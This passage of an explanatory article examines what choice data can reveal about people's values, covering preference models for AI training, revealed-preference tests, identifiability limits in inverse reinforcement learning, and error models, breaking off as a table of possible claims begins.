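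The Nash policy can give quite different results from maximizing a score. Suppose A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent of the time, and C beats A 60 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of judgements on each pair, a Bradley-Terry model gives A the highest score because of its large win over B. A system that maximizes the score would always produce A, although C usually beats A. The Nash policy produces A and B one-sixth of the time each, and C two-thirds of the time. This is a reasonable compromise between conflicting judgements, but it isn't an estimate of what anyone values, because the policy would be the same whether the cycle came from three groups with firm views or one group that couldn't decide.

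Mixture models are meant to find those groups by estimating a separate reward function for each type of annotator. Raheja and Pochhi explain that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify the types. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half ranked them C, A, B. Everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second, but the pooled comparisons are identical. Developers can avoid this problem by asking people to rank three or more responses, or by recording who made each judgement and giving each person several linked pairs.

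The remaining option is to filter the data. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million comparisons and trained on 26 million. In the automated stage, they kept comparisons that their best reward model predicted with high confidence, and used AI judges to check others. This can make the data look more consistent by removing a lot of careless labelling. It can also do so by removing accurate reports of unusual preferences, because a reward model trained on pooled data tends to expect the majority's answer.

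Filtering by each annotator's own consistency avoids that problem, but it can change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the data too permissive. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so part of this difference may come from the scale. In that case, the filter would favour people with stricter views as well as those with more stable ones.

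## What can be recovered from choices that pass?

Filtering out inconsistent annotators is only useful if the remaining annotators' choices show what those people value. But perfectly consistent choices only show that at least one utility function fits them. Usually infinitely many fit, and these can predict different future choices for the same person.

### Two utility functions for one shopper

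Afriat's theorem gives a way to build a utility function. Suppose a person bought bundle xₜ at prices pₜ on each trip t. The construction uses numbers uₜ (the utility of each purchase) and λₜ (the value of an extra unit of money on that trip) that satisfy the inequalities in the theorem's third statement.

The utility of any bundle x, including bundles the person never bought, is then

U(x) = the smallest value of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all trips t.

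This function fits because a bundle that was affordable on trip t cost no more than xₜ, so its utility is at most uₜ. The inequalities ensure that xₜ itself has utility uₜ, so no affordable bundle had higher utility.

Many sets of numbers satisfy the inequalities. Krishnamurthy finds one with a linear program whose objective is always zero, so every set that satisfies them is equally optimal.

The consistent shopper from the first section bought 2 apples and 4 loaves at prices (1,2), then 1 apple and 8 loaves at prices (2,1), spending 10 each time. With a apples and b loaves, the function built there was

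U(a,b) = the smaller of (a + 2b − 10) and (2a + b − 5).

Setting λ₁ to 8, λ₂ to 1, u₁ to 0 and u₂ to 2 gives another:

V(a,b) = the smaller of 8(a + 2b − 10) and (2a + b − 8).

Now suppose both goods cost 1 and the shopper has 9 to spend.

| Basket | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 apples, 4 loaves (first purchase) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 apple, 8 loaves (second purchase) | 5 | 2 |
| 2 apples, 7 loaves | 6 | 3 |
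| 7 apples, 2 loaves | 1 | 8 |

Both U and V fit every choice the shopper has made, but the best basket on the new budget is 2 apples and 7 loaves under U and 7 apples and 2 loaves under V.

If the shopper spends all 9, any basket with at least 1 apple and fewer than 8 is consistent with the two earlier purchases under GARP, so the data rule out only the two ends of the budget line. More purchases on budget lines that cross would narrow the range. Because more than one utility function can fit the same choices, Krishnamurthy recommends estimating the whole set of functions that fit and basing predictions on that set, instead of picking one.

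### Order and strength

The gaps between utilities are even less certain than the order. The second purchase is 5 points above the first under U and 2 points above it under V. Neither gap's size is meaningful, because the shopper's choices depend only on the order.

The gaps between utilities matter when a choice involves chance. Suppose a person prefers meal A to meal B and meal B to meal C, and an assistant can either order B or enter a draw with equal chances of A and C. If the utilities of A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, the assistant should order B. If they are 10, 1 and 0, it should enter the draw. The person's choices among the three meals are consistent with both sets of utilities.

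In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what unlimited data of various kinds would reveal about a reward function. One kind is comparisons between trajectories, or step-by-step records of what happened. If people always pick the trajectory with more total reward, their comparisons show the order of the totals but generally not the size of the gaps between them. Choosing well when outcomes are uncertain can depend on the size of those gaps.

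People who make mistakes can reveal more about their values than people who don't, because how often they choose each option indicates how strongly they prefer it. Under Boltzmann rationality with β set to 1, choosing A over B 73 per cent of the time implies a reward gap of 1, and 88 per cent implies a gap of 2. If people also compare short pieces of trajectories with nothing happening, their answers determine the reward's zero point. Skalse and colleagues stress that these inferences depend heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form, and on having enough repeated judgements to know the percentages.

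Error-free choices between gambles also reveal the strength of a person's preferences, if that person maximizes expected utility. In the experiment with three risky accounts, only 16 per cent of students came close to doing so.

### The same routine with different rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has the additional problem that an action can be attractive in itself or because of where it leads. IRL describes a person's situation as a state, and their rule for choosing actions in each state as a policy. It multiplies the weight of a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay.

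Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterizes all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state, and label the actions so that the person's usual action in every state is a₁. Let R be the list of rewards, P₁ the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under a₁, and Pₐ the same matrix for another action a. The policy is optimal if, for every other action and in every state,

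(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the person collects from each state by sticking to the routine. The condition means that no other action would lead to better states on average. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, because it makes the left side zero. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly, but ruling them out takes another assumption. Ng and Russell's algorithm picks a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible, but nothing in the person's behaviour shows that this reward is the true one.

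Excluding constant rewards is not enough. Suppose someone takes the train to a library instead of walking to a park. Here are two explanations:

| | Train | Library | Walk | Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys the destinations | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Enjoys the journeys | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Both explanations give the library trip a total of 4 and the park trip a total of 3, so both predict the train.

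This is an example of potential shaping. Attach any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and change the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The example has no discounting, so γ is 1. The potential is 4 at the library, 3 at the park and 0 elsewhere, which moves the reward from each destination to the journey there. The added terms cancel along any route, except for the potential of the starting point, which is the same whatever the person does. Ng and colleagues proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that, apart from rescaling, this is the only kind of change to a reward that is certain to leave the best policies the same without further assumptions about the environment.

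When the environment is known and fixed, even more rewards fit the same choices. Raising the library's reward from 4 to 400 wouldn't change what an error-free person does, because optimal behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy leaves fewer possible rewards. It determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes that keep each action's average reward the same, such as moving reward from days when a train is late to days when it is on time.

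The ambiguity is harmless if a system only has to reproduce the behaviour in the same environment. It can also be harmless when rewards change by a known amount. For example, if someone pays the person 2 to walk, then under both explanations the park trip is worth 5 and the person will walk.

But if the train line is rerouted to the park and a new footpath leads to the library, someone who enjoys the destinations will now walk, while someone who enjoys the journeys will still take the train. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards can depend on where an action leads, a reward that fits one environment perfectly can imply almost anything about actions that have different effects in another.

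*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns its reward from city traffic and then fails on rural roads. The paper compares inverse reinforcement learning with dynamic discrete choice, a field in which economists have inferred preferences from sequences of decisions since the 1980s. Both fields use nearly the same equations and face the same ambiguity, but economists worry about it more because they mainly want to predict how people will respond to new policies.

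### A test that everyone passes

If a person's choices all come from a single environment and there are no restrictions on the reward, a reward that fits those choices well is no evidence that the person is pursuing something.

Suppose someone chooses a routine by rolling a die once for each state and then always follows it. A reward of 1 for the action the routine prescribes in each state, and 0 for every other action, makes the routine optimal because it receives the maximum reward at every step. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions this construction as one of the problem's pathological cases. If the person instead rolls the die again on every visit to a state, a constant reward makes all their actions optimal. The test therefore has no power to detect random choice, however long the observer watches.

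Allowing for noisy choices doesn't help. In the maximum-entropy model, a person maximizes reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. With the weight on the bonus set to 1, the probability of action a in state s is

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / [sum of exp Q(s,a′) over all actions a′].

Here Q(s,a) is the immediate reward r(s,a) plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and the value of a state is

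V(s) = log [sum of exp Q(s,a′) over all actions a′].

Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and set r(s,a) = log π(a|s). The model then reproduces the policy exactly:

1. Suppose that every state has a value of zero. Then Q(s,a) is just log π(a|s).
2. So exp Q(s,a) equals π(a|s), and these probabilities add up to 1 in each state.
3. The value of each state is therefore log 1 = 0, as supposed, and the model's choice probabilities are the ones we started with.

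If someone takes the train 90 per cent of the time and walks 10 per cent, the rewards are −0.11 and −2.30. If they choose between the two by flipping a coin, both rewards are −0.69. These rewards only encode how often the person takes each action, and they would be the same wherever the train went.

Cao and colleagues prove that this reward is one of infinitely many. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and makes v the value of each state:

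r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state).

With ten states and four actions, there are 40 rewards to estimate. The policy supplies only 30 independent probabilities, because the four in each state must add up to 1. That leaves ten numbers undetermined, one for each state.

Successfully predicting the person's later behaviour in the same environment wouldn't show that the person maximizes anything either, because a record of how often they took each action in the past would predict it just as well. Good predictions here show that the person has stable habits.

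GARP has power because the same utility function must explain choices on different budgets. If the function could change with the prices, an economist could invent a new one for each purchase and everyone would pass. Similarly, an unrestricted reward can explain any behavior in a single environment, and a reward model that could give every response its own score can fit any choices if no response appears in more than one comparison. In practice, the neural network restricts the reward model because it has to score similar responses in similar ways.

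### What makes the test meaningful again

Adding assumptions or data can narrow the set of rewards that fit the choices. Some additions also make it possible for no reward to fit, which a test of rationality requires.

| What the observer adds | Which rewards still fit | Can the test fail? |
|---|---|---|
| A known discount factor | Many | No |
| Also a known reward for one action in each state | One | No |
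| A reward built from a few features | Usually far fewer | Yes |
| Two sufficiently different environments with the same reward | One, up to an added constant | Yes |

(The table assumes the maximum-entropy model and an observer who knows how each environment works.)

Economists call **an action with a known reward** a normalizing or anchor action. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialized fiction by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang, in which readers could quit at any point and the researchers set the reward for quitting to zero. Suppose a series has two episodes, and a reader starts the first 73 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent. The log odds give Q values of 1 and 0 for reading them. Nothing follows the second episode, so its reward equals its Q value of 0. Having the choice to read the second episode or quit has a value of log 2, or about 0.69. With a discount factor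 of 0.9, the first episode's own reward is therefore 1 − 0.9 × 0.69, or about 0.38. With a discount factor of 0.5 it would be 0.65, so the estimate depends on knowing how much the reader cares about the future.

The inferred rewards also depend on what quitting is assumed to be worth. If quitting at either point is worth 1, because the reader has something else to do, the same behaviour implies rewards of 0.48 for the first episode and 1 for the second, so the second now looks better instead of the first. The behaviour can't show which assumption is right, because the model has as many unknown rewards as there are independent probabilities and fits any behaviour perfectly under either assumption. Rawat and Rust therefore call the assumption "far from innocuous".

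The best check is to change the environment and see whether the model's predictions hold. According to Rawat and Rust, Lee and colleagues' model, fitted to the control group of a field experiment, accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group. This is much better evidence than a good fit to the original data.

A test can require the reward to depend on only a few features. Suppose someone moves between a kitchen and a study, and at each step can stay or switch. If the reward depends only on the room, and one room is better, the best routine is to go to the better room and stay there. Someone who always switches fails the test, and so does someone who always stays where they are. Two of the four possible fixed routines pass, so a routine chosen at random fails half the time. Without the restriction, a reward for switching would explain the person who always switches. Before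 running the test, the observer has to decide whether the person might enjoy the walk, and therefore whether to allow that explanation.

Restricting the reward can also make it carry over better to new environments. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged ant, trained to imitate an expert, that failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. The ant learned to crawl when trained on a reward from a method that tries to separate the reward from its potential. However, the proof that this method works requires that rewards depend only on the state and that actions have deterministic effects.

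In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) let the reward change over time and look for the explanation that needs the fewest changes. Letting the reward change makes the ambiguity worse, and every policy still has some explanation. But the number of changes needed could measure inconsistency, since random behaviour would typically need very frequent changes.

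**Several environments.** Return to the train and the library, and suppose that the person chooses with some noise. Before the line is rerouted, the log odds of taking the train are

(train − walk) + (library − park),

where each word stands for its reward. After the destinations swap, the log odds are

(train − walk) − (library − park).

If the person takes the train 73 per cent of the time before the change and 27 per cent after it, the log odds are 1 and −1. The person therefore prefers the library to the park by 1 and is indifferent between the journeys. If they take the train 73 per cent of the time in both cases, they prefer the train by 1 and are indifferent between the destinations. (Adding the same amount to both destinations would still change nothing, so this small example doesn't reveal everything.)

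Cao and colleagues prove that at most one reward, up to an added constant, can explain the policies in two sufficiently different environments. With ten states and four actions, the two policies contain 60 independent probabilities, while the reward has only 39 free parameters, ignoring the constant. The policies must therefore meet 21 separate conditions for one reward to explain both, and unrelated behaviour in the two environments would almost never meet them all. The same result holds if the environment stays the same but the discount factor changes in a known way, provided the change makes enough difference.

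Not every difference between environments is enough to identify the reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same altered reward. Small differences also magnify measurement error. If the rerouted train went to the park only 10 per cent of the time and the walk stayed the same, the log odds would change by a tenth of the difference between library and park. Any error in measuring that change would be ten times larger in the estimated preference.

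The reward must also be the same in both environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers two experts who act in different environments but share a reward. Assuming a shared reward may be reasonable for two robots with the same programming, but if the experts are people, a failed test could just mean that they want different things.

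To use any of these methods, we also need to know what the person believes. If the person wrongly thought the train went to the park, taking it would suggest they preferred the park. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that instead assumed servers wanted to win the game, and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances.

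### Testing before estimating

Krishnamurthy's version of IRL tests for consistency before estimating anything, and people can fail the test. Each set of prices acts as a different environment, and one utility function has to explain the responses to all of them.

The observer can also choose the prices, whereas in classical IRL the observer only watches. The observer can therefore avoid budgets that hardly cross and pick ones on which a person who isn't maximizing anything would probably fail the test. Krishnamurthy also adapts the test to noisy measurements and designs the budgets to maximize its power for a given rate of false alarms.

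This method suits repeated, separate choices of quantities better than long sequences of actions. It treats each response as a new choice from a budget, so it doesn't model how one choice affects the options available later, which is the main concern of classical IRL. It also needs at least two goods, because with only one, buying as much as possible maximizes every increasing utility function. Even when the observer chooses the budgets well, a set of utility functions fits any choices that pass, so the order of some bundles remains unsettled and the strength of every preference unknown.

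## What can be recovered from choices that fail?

Researchers have two main ways to infer values from the choices of people who violate GARP. One is to keep only the comparisons that a person's other choices don't contradict. The other is to assume that people make a particular kind of error and estimate which values, combined with those errors, best explain their choices.

### Keeping what the choices agree on

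Economists have proposed several ways to rank options from inconsistent choices, and a small example shows how three of them differ. Suppose a café offers someone every possible menu of two or more drinks from tea, coffee, juice and water, 11 menus in all. The person takes tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, as in the first section, and takes tea when all three are on the menu. They never take water, and adding it to a menu doesn't change their choice.

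Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's strict unambiguous choice relation ranks x above y if the person sometimes chose x when y was available and never chose y when x was available. It ranks tea above coffee, coffee above juice, and everything else above water. It doesn't rank tea against juice, because the person chose each at least once when the other was available.

Hiroki Nishimura's transitive core is stricter. It keeps x over y only if the person chose x when y was available and their choices involving every third option z fit that ranking. If they chose z over x, they must also have chosen z over y, and if they chose y over z, they must also have chosen x over z. Tea over coffee fails because the person chose juice over tea but never juice over coffee. Coffee over juice fails because they chose juice over tea but never coffee over tea. Only the three comparisons with water remain.

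The swaps index, from Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester, gives every complete ranking a total. For each choice, it counts the drinks on the menu that rank above the one the person took, then adds up these counts. The ranking tea, coffee, juice, water has a total of two, because the person twice took juice when tea was available. Every other ranking has a total of at least four, so the method selects this one.

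| Comparison | Unambiguous choice | Transitive core | Swaps ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea or coffee | Tea | – | Tea |
| Coffee or juice | Coffee | – | Coffee |
| Tea or juice | – | – | Tea |
| Any other drink or water | The other drink | The other drink | The other drink |
| Average drinks left per menu | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1 |

A swaps ranking can always be found, but the evidence for it can be weak. The person chose tea over juice twice and juice over tea twice, so tea ranks higher only because of how both compare with coffee.

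The unambiguous choice relation needs a lot of data to work properly. If the person had made only the three pairwise choices among the hot drinks and juice, no other choice would have directly contradicted them, and the relation would have kept the whole cycle.

### How precise the rankings are

In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Elias Bouacida and Daniel Martin applied the first two relations to two datasets of real choices. The first came from an experiment in which 102 Italian students chose between ways of receiving €48 in instalments over nine months. Each student saw two sets of four payment plans and chose from all 11 menus in each set. The second dataset covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 Americans living alone, with each month's purchases grouped into six goods.

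| | Students | Shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| People with cycles | 53% | 100% |
| Comparisons kept, unambiguous choice | 80% | 99.2% |
| Comparisons kept, transitive core | 76% | 98.5% |
| Options left per menu, unambiguous choice | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Options left per menu, transitive core | 1.38 | 1.60 |
| Precision, unambiguous choice | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| Precision if people chose at random | 0.22 | 0.94 |
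| Highest possible precision | 0.58 | 0.96 |

(All rows after the first cover only people with cycles. Precision is 1 minus the average share of a menu that the relation leaves.)

The students' menus had about 2.5 options on average. The unambiguous choice relation narrowed these to 1.3, more than twice as precise as random choices would have allowed. Most of the students' contradictions involved very few pairs. Of the students with cycles, 52 per cent were missing only one comparison out of 12.

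Nearly all the precision in the shoppers' rankings comes from their budgets. Someone who spends $300 one month and $200 the next usually reveals a preference for the larger basket, and the smaller budget gives them no chance to contradict it. Random choosers with the same budgets would have produced almost equally precise rankings. The average shopper directly contradicted themselves on only about 29 of 7,140 pairs of baskets. The data also didn't include every possible menu, and the unambiguous choice relation still contained cycles for 19 per cent of shoppers, while the transitive core contained none for any shopper.

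Bouacida and Martin also held back some menus and tried to predict the missing choices. When they held back one menu, 91 per cent of students' choices were among the options that the unambiguous choice relation allowed, compared with about 53 per cent for random choices. For shoppers the figure was 69 per cent, with about two baskets allowed per menu.

Each menu consisted of the baskets the shopper could have afforded with the money they spent that month, so the one they bought was always the most expensive. A rule that picked the most expensive basket would have been right every time, even when the menu contained dozens of baskets.

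A precise ranking can also be a poor guide to what is good for someone. If a shop always puts the same cereal at eye level and a shopper always takes it, both relations rank that cereal above the others. Bernheim and Rangel let researchers exclude choices made in misleading circumstances, but the choices don't show which circumstances are misleading, and Bouacida and Martin excluded no choices. Bouacida and Martin expect less precision where someone manipulates how the options appear, and they leave open whether the guidance is good.

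### When no utility function fits best

A researcher may prefer to find the utility function that comes closest to explaining the choices, but *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* proves that a closest function usually doesn't exist if the candidates include every continuous function that rises with quantity.

The apple and loaf shopper shows why there may be no best-fitting utility function. Their choices still conflict when one of the two budgets is shrunk to exactly 80 per cent, so their Varian index comes from shrinking it to just under that. One utility function fits with that budget at 79 per cent, another fits at 79.9 per cent, and there is always another that fits even closer to 80. The same problem arises with the swaps index for bundles of goods whenever choices violate GARP, and almost always with the CCEI. The Houtman-Maks index avoids it by counting whole purchases. For some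 narrower theories, including risk-averse expected utility, researchers can choose a measure of fit that does have a best function.

A related theorem shows that no index can both change smoothly with the data and reserve its perfect score for consistent choices. An earlier shopper violated GARP but had a perfect CCEI, because their second basket would have cost exactly the first trip's budget. With slightly fewer apples and more loaves, that basket would have cost just over the budget, and the choices would have been consistent. An index must either give these nearly identical datasets clearly different scores or give the inconsistent one a perfect score.

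The paper's solution is to look for agreement among all the utility functions that fit well enough. One bundle is robustly preferred to another if every utility function above some level of fit ranks the first at least as high as the second.

The researchers applied this to 267 American households that regularly bought soda, only 16 of which satisfied GARP. They estimated how much more of other drinks would make up for 25 per cent less soda. With the Varian index, the median lower bound was 10 per cent and the median upper bound was 63 per cent. With 40 per cent more of the other drinks, about 40 per cent of households preferred the new combination and 10 per cent preferred the old one. The researchers couldn't tell from the data which one the other half preferred.

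### Inconsistency or the wrong formula?

Researchers often avoid this problem by fitting a specific formula, but then the formula may be wrong. Yoram Halevy, Dotan Persitz and Lanny Zrill showed in 2018 how to separate the two causes of a poor fit:

misfit of the formula = inconsistency + misspecification.

Inconsistency is how far the choices are from fitting any increasing utility function. Misspecification is the additional misfit, in the same units, that comes from requiring the utility function to follow a specific formula.

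In the earlier example, a person paid 12 tokens for a coin-flip gamble when they could have had an equivalent one for 9. A single choice can't violate GARP, so their inconsistency is zero. But no expected utility function fits unless the budget shrinks by at least a quarter, and all of that misfit is misspecification. In the experiment with three risky accounts, the median scores (0.968 for some utility function and 0.874 for expected utility) suggest that roughly three quarters of the typical student's misfit came from assuming expected utility.

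A more flexible formula can reduce misspecification but not inconsistency. A researcher who doesn't separate them may treat unusual tastes as mistakes.

### Treating contradictions as errors

AI researchers usually assume Boltzmann choice, in which β measures how reliably people pick the better option. If someone takes tea over coffee 88 per cent of the time and β is 1, tea is worth 2 more than coffee. If β is 2, tea is worth 1 more. Both predict the same choices, so someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can look the same as someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) lists this trade-off among the limits on what behaviour can reveal.

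Economists use the same model but interpret it differently. Rawat and Rust explain that economists assume the person chooses optimally and knows things the researcher can't see. On this view, the person wants coffee on the other 12 per cent of days, perhaps because they slept badly. An assistant that always served tea would be right if the coffee choices were mistakes, but wrong on those days if the person wanted coffee. Researchers can't tell which is the case from the percentages alone.

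The Boltzmann choice model is most misleading when people keep making the same error. Suppose someone wants to give up smoking but still smokes on nine evenings out of ten. With β at 1, fitting the model gives smoking a value log 9, or about 2.2, higher than not smoking. If they keep smoking at the same rate, more observations make this estimate more precise but don't correct it.

### Can behaviour reveal both values and errors?

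An algorithm might try to learn both a person's values and their errors from the same behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's reasoning and biases and turns rewards into behaviour. An observer sees only that behaviour, p(R).

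For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, if only one that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour anyway. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function at all. If someone smokes every evening, for example, each of these explanations fits perfectly:

| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| To smoke | They do what is best |
| Not to smoke | They do what is worst |
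| Nothing in particular | They smoke every evening regardless |
| Not to smoke | They give in to cravings |

Observing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can resolve much of the ambiguity about their rewards. This doesn't work when the observer doesn't know how the person errs, because the observer can extend each explanation of the person's choices to any new environment.

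Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue that it doesn't solve the problem:

1. Any planner and reward that fit can generate the behaviour. The shortest program for the behaviour therefore can't be much longer than the shortest program for any such pair.
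2. A few more instructions turn a program for the behaviour into a degenerate explanation, such as a person who wants nothing and simply behaves that way.
3. Degenerate explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. Every sensible explanation therefore has an opposite of similar simplicity, in which the person wants what the sensible one says they want to avoid.

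The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one. Whatever an AI system does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function it can't rule out.

They also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

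This is the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is complicated, and a complicated account of desires and biases could still be the shortest program that generates it. Physicists also accept complicated laws when nothing shorter explains the data. But even if the sensible account is the shortest, it would be only slightly shorter than its rivals. The choice of programming language can change which of two programs of similar length is shorter, and that choice seems a poor basis for deciding whether someone wants to smoke.

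### Adding assumptions or other evidence

People infer each other's desires and mistakes all the time, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, and suggest building some of these into the algorithm that infers values. For instance, assuming that people are at least weakly rational would rule out the possibility that someone always does what is worst by their own values.

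It is unclear how many such assumptions an algorithm needs. Stuart Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) describes an optimistic case in which the algorithm starts with a few labelled examples of biases and can learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction, because its concept of a preference matches people's. In the paper's pessimistic case, some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases, so the algorithm misclassifies anything far from its examples. It also treats a psychology paper as only more behaviour to predict.

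In a reply to Armstrong, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. The smoker may approve of a plan to quit, which is evidence that smoking is the mistake. This helps only if the biases that affect actions differ from those that affect approval, and someone still has to decide whether to trust actions or approval when they conflict.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck let people decide this for themselves in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). Participants first said which axioms, such as transitivity, they wanted their choices to follow, with money at stake. They then chose between lotteries. If someone's choices broke an axiom they had endorsed, they could change the choices, give up the axiom or leave the conflict alone. Many participants wanted to follow the axioms and changed their choices to fit them, which suggests that the original choices were mistakes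 by their own standards. (In the reliability study where revisions made people slightly less consistent, they revised random choices and hadn't endorsed any axioms.)

Whether people endorse an axiom is some of the most useful evidence on the question, because it comes from the people whose values are at issue. But their endorsement can depend on how researchers present the axiom. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued for one answer to Allais's problem, and some participants then changed their minds about what was rational.

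Researchers can also study how people behave when the reward is already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it can predict the reward behind new behaviour without an explicit model of the demonstrator's errors. On robotics tasks, the network inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allowed.

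The method works only if people behave the same way in new tasks as in the training examples. Experimenters can know what someone is trying to do by paying them to reach a target. But people may make different mistakes when they choose a diet or a career, and nobody has a list of the right answers for those choices.

An algorithm can also learn a model of how people plan instead of assuming one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, found that learning the model can work better than assuming the wrong bias. However, their method replaced exact planning with an approximation that a network could learn, which lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. They recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

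### How much a wrong error model matters

Small mistakes in the error model can greatly change the values inferred from choices. Suppose someone picks A over B 99 per cent of the time. Under Boltzmann choice with β at 1, A is worth log 99, or about 4.6, more than B. If we assume that they press the wrong button 0.9 per cent of the time, the estimated difference rises to about 6.9. At 1 per cent, slips account for every choice of B, and the difference could be arbitrarily large.

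Schwarzer and colleagues summarize a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate that assuming the wrong behaviour model almost always leads to the wrong reward function. Assuming Boltzmann choice, for example, identifies the best policies in the long run only if people take the best action more often than any other, which the smoker who wants to quit does not do.

In 2023 Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed that when actions can vary continuously, as in steering a car, arbitrarily small errors in the behaviour model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. This is a worst-case result, and the three also found conditions under which the reward error stays in proportion to the model error.

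A good fit doesn't show that the error model is right, since the maximum-entropy model can fit almost any behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if a person doesn't choose as the model assumes, the model still implies a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the person's own. The user can't tell from the output whether this has happened.

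If researchers know how people err, the errors can help reveal what people prefer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person has to risk falling into a hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the rewards are, so their choice doesn't show which one they prefer. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which does show their preference.

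### People who are still learning

Some errors disappear with experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer from someone still discovering their own tastes, such as the film viewer trying out genres. They first assume only that the viewer's average regret shrinks towards zero. Regret here is how much less the viewer enjoys their films than if they had always watched their favourite genre.

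The observer can then do almost as well as the viewer by always guessing that the viewer's favourite genre is the one the viewer watched last. If the viewer's total regret after T films is at most f(T), the total regret from following these guesses is at most 1 + f(T).

But the observer can't reliably learn how much the viewer likes each genre. Whatever method the observer uses, there is some viewer for whom the total error grows in proportion to the number of films. Someone who has settled on thrillers may behave the same way whether they find comedies almost as good or can't stand them.

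Recovering those differences requires a stronger assumption. If the viewer makes Boltzmann errors with a known β, and their beliefs about their own tastes converge on the truth, the observer can estimate the value of every genre, up to an added constant, from how often the viewer picks it, with an average error that shrinks over time. These results are proved for idealized learners, and several cases remain conjectures.

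Other people never learn the truth. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies users with permanent biases in how they perceive results. Suppose two apps work 60 and 20 per cent of the time, and a user mistakes half of all failures for successes. To this user, the apps will seem to work 80 and 60 per cent of the time. The user will choose exactly like an unbiased user whose apps really do work that often, provided that both start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, so an observer can't distinguish the two by watching their choices, however many there are.

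Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. In the model, the more confident someone is in an option, the more likely they are to dismiss its failures, so they may stick with a worse option forever. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect the bias by making the favoured option fail many times in a row. A biased person who was confident enough at the start will probably keep choosing it after an unbiased person would probably have given up.

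The proof doesn't cover biases that are independent of the person's beliefs, and nobody has yet shown whether passive observation could detect confirmation bias. The test also requires an AI system to give people bad results on purpose, which may be acceptable for film recommendations but would be hard to justify for medical advice.

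## What may a value-inference system claim from such data?

Choices alone can't show what someone values, but they can support more modest claims. Suppose an assistant in an office canteen records what a worker called Maya orders for lunch each day. After three months, its developers might want to make any of the five claims below. This list is a proposal, not an established standard.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
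|---|---|---|---|
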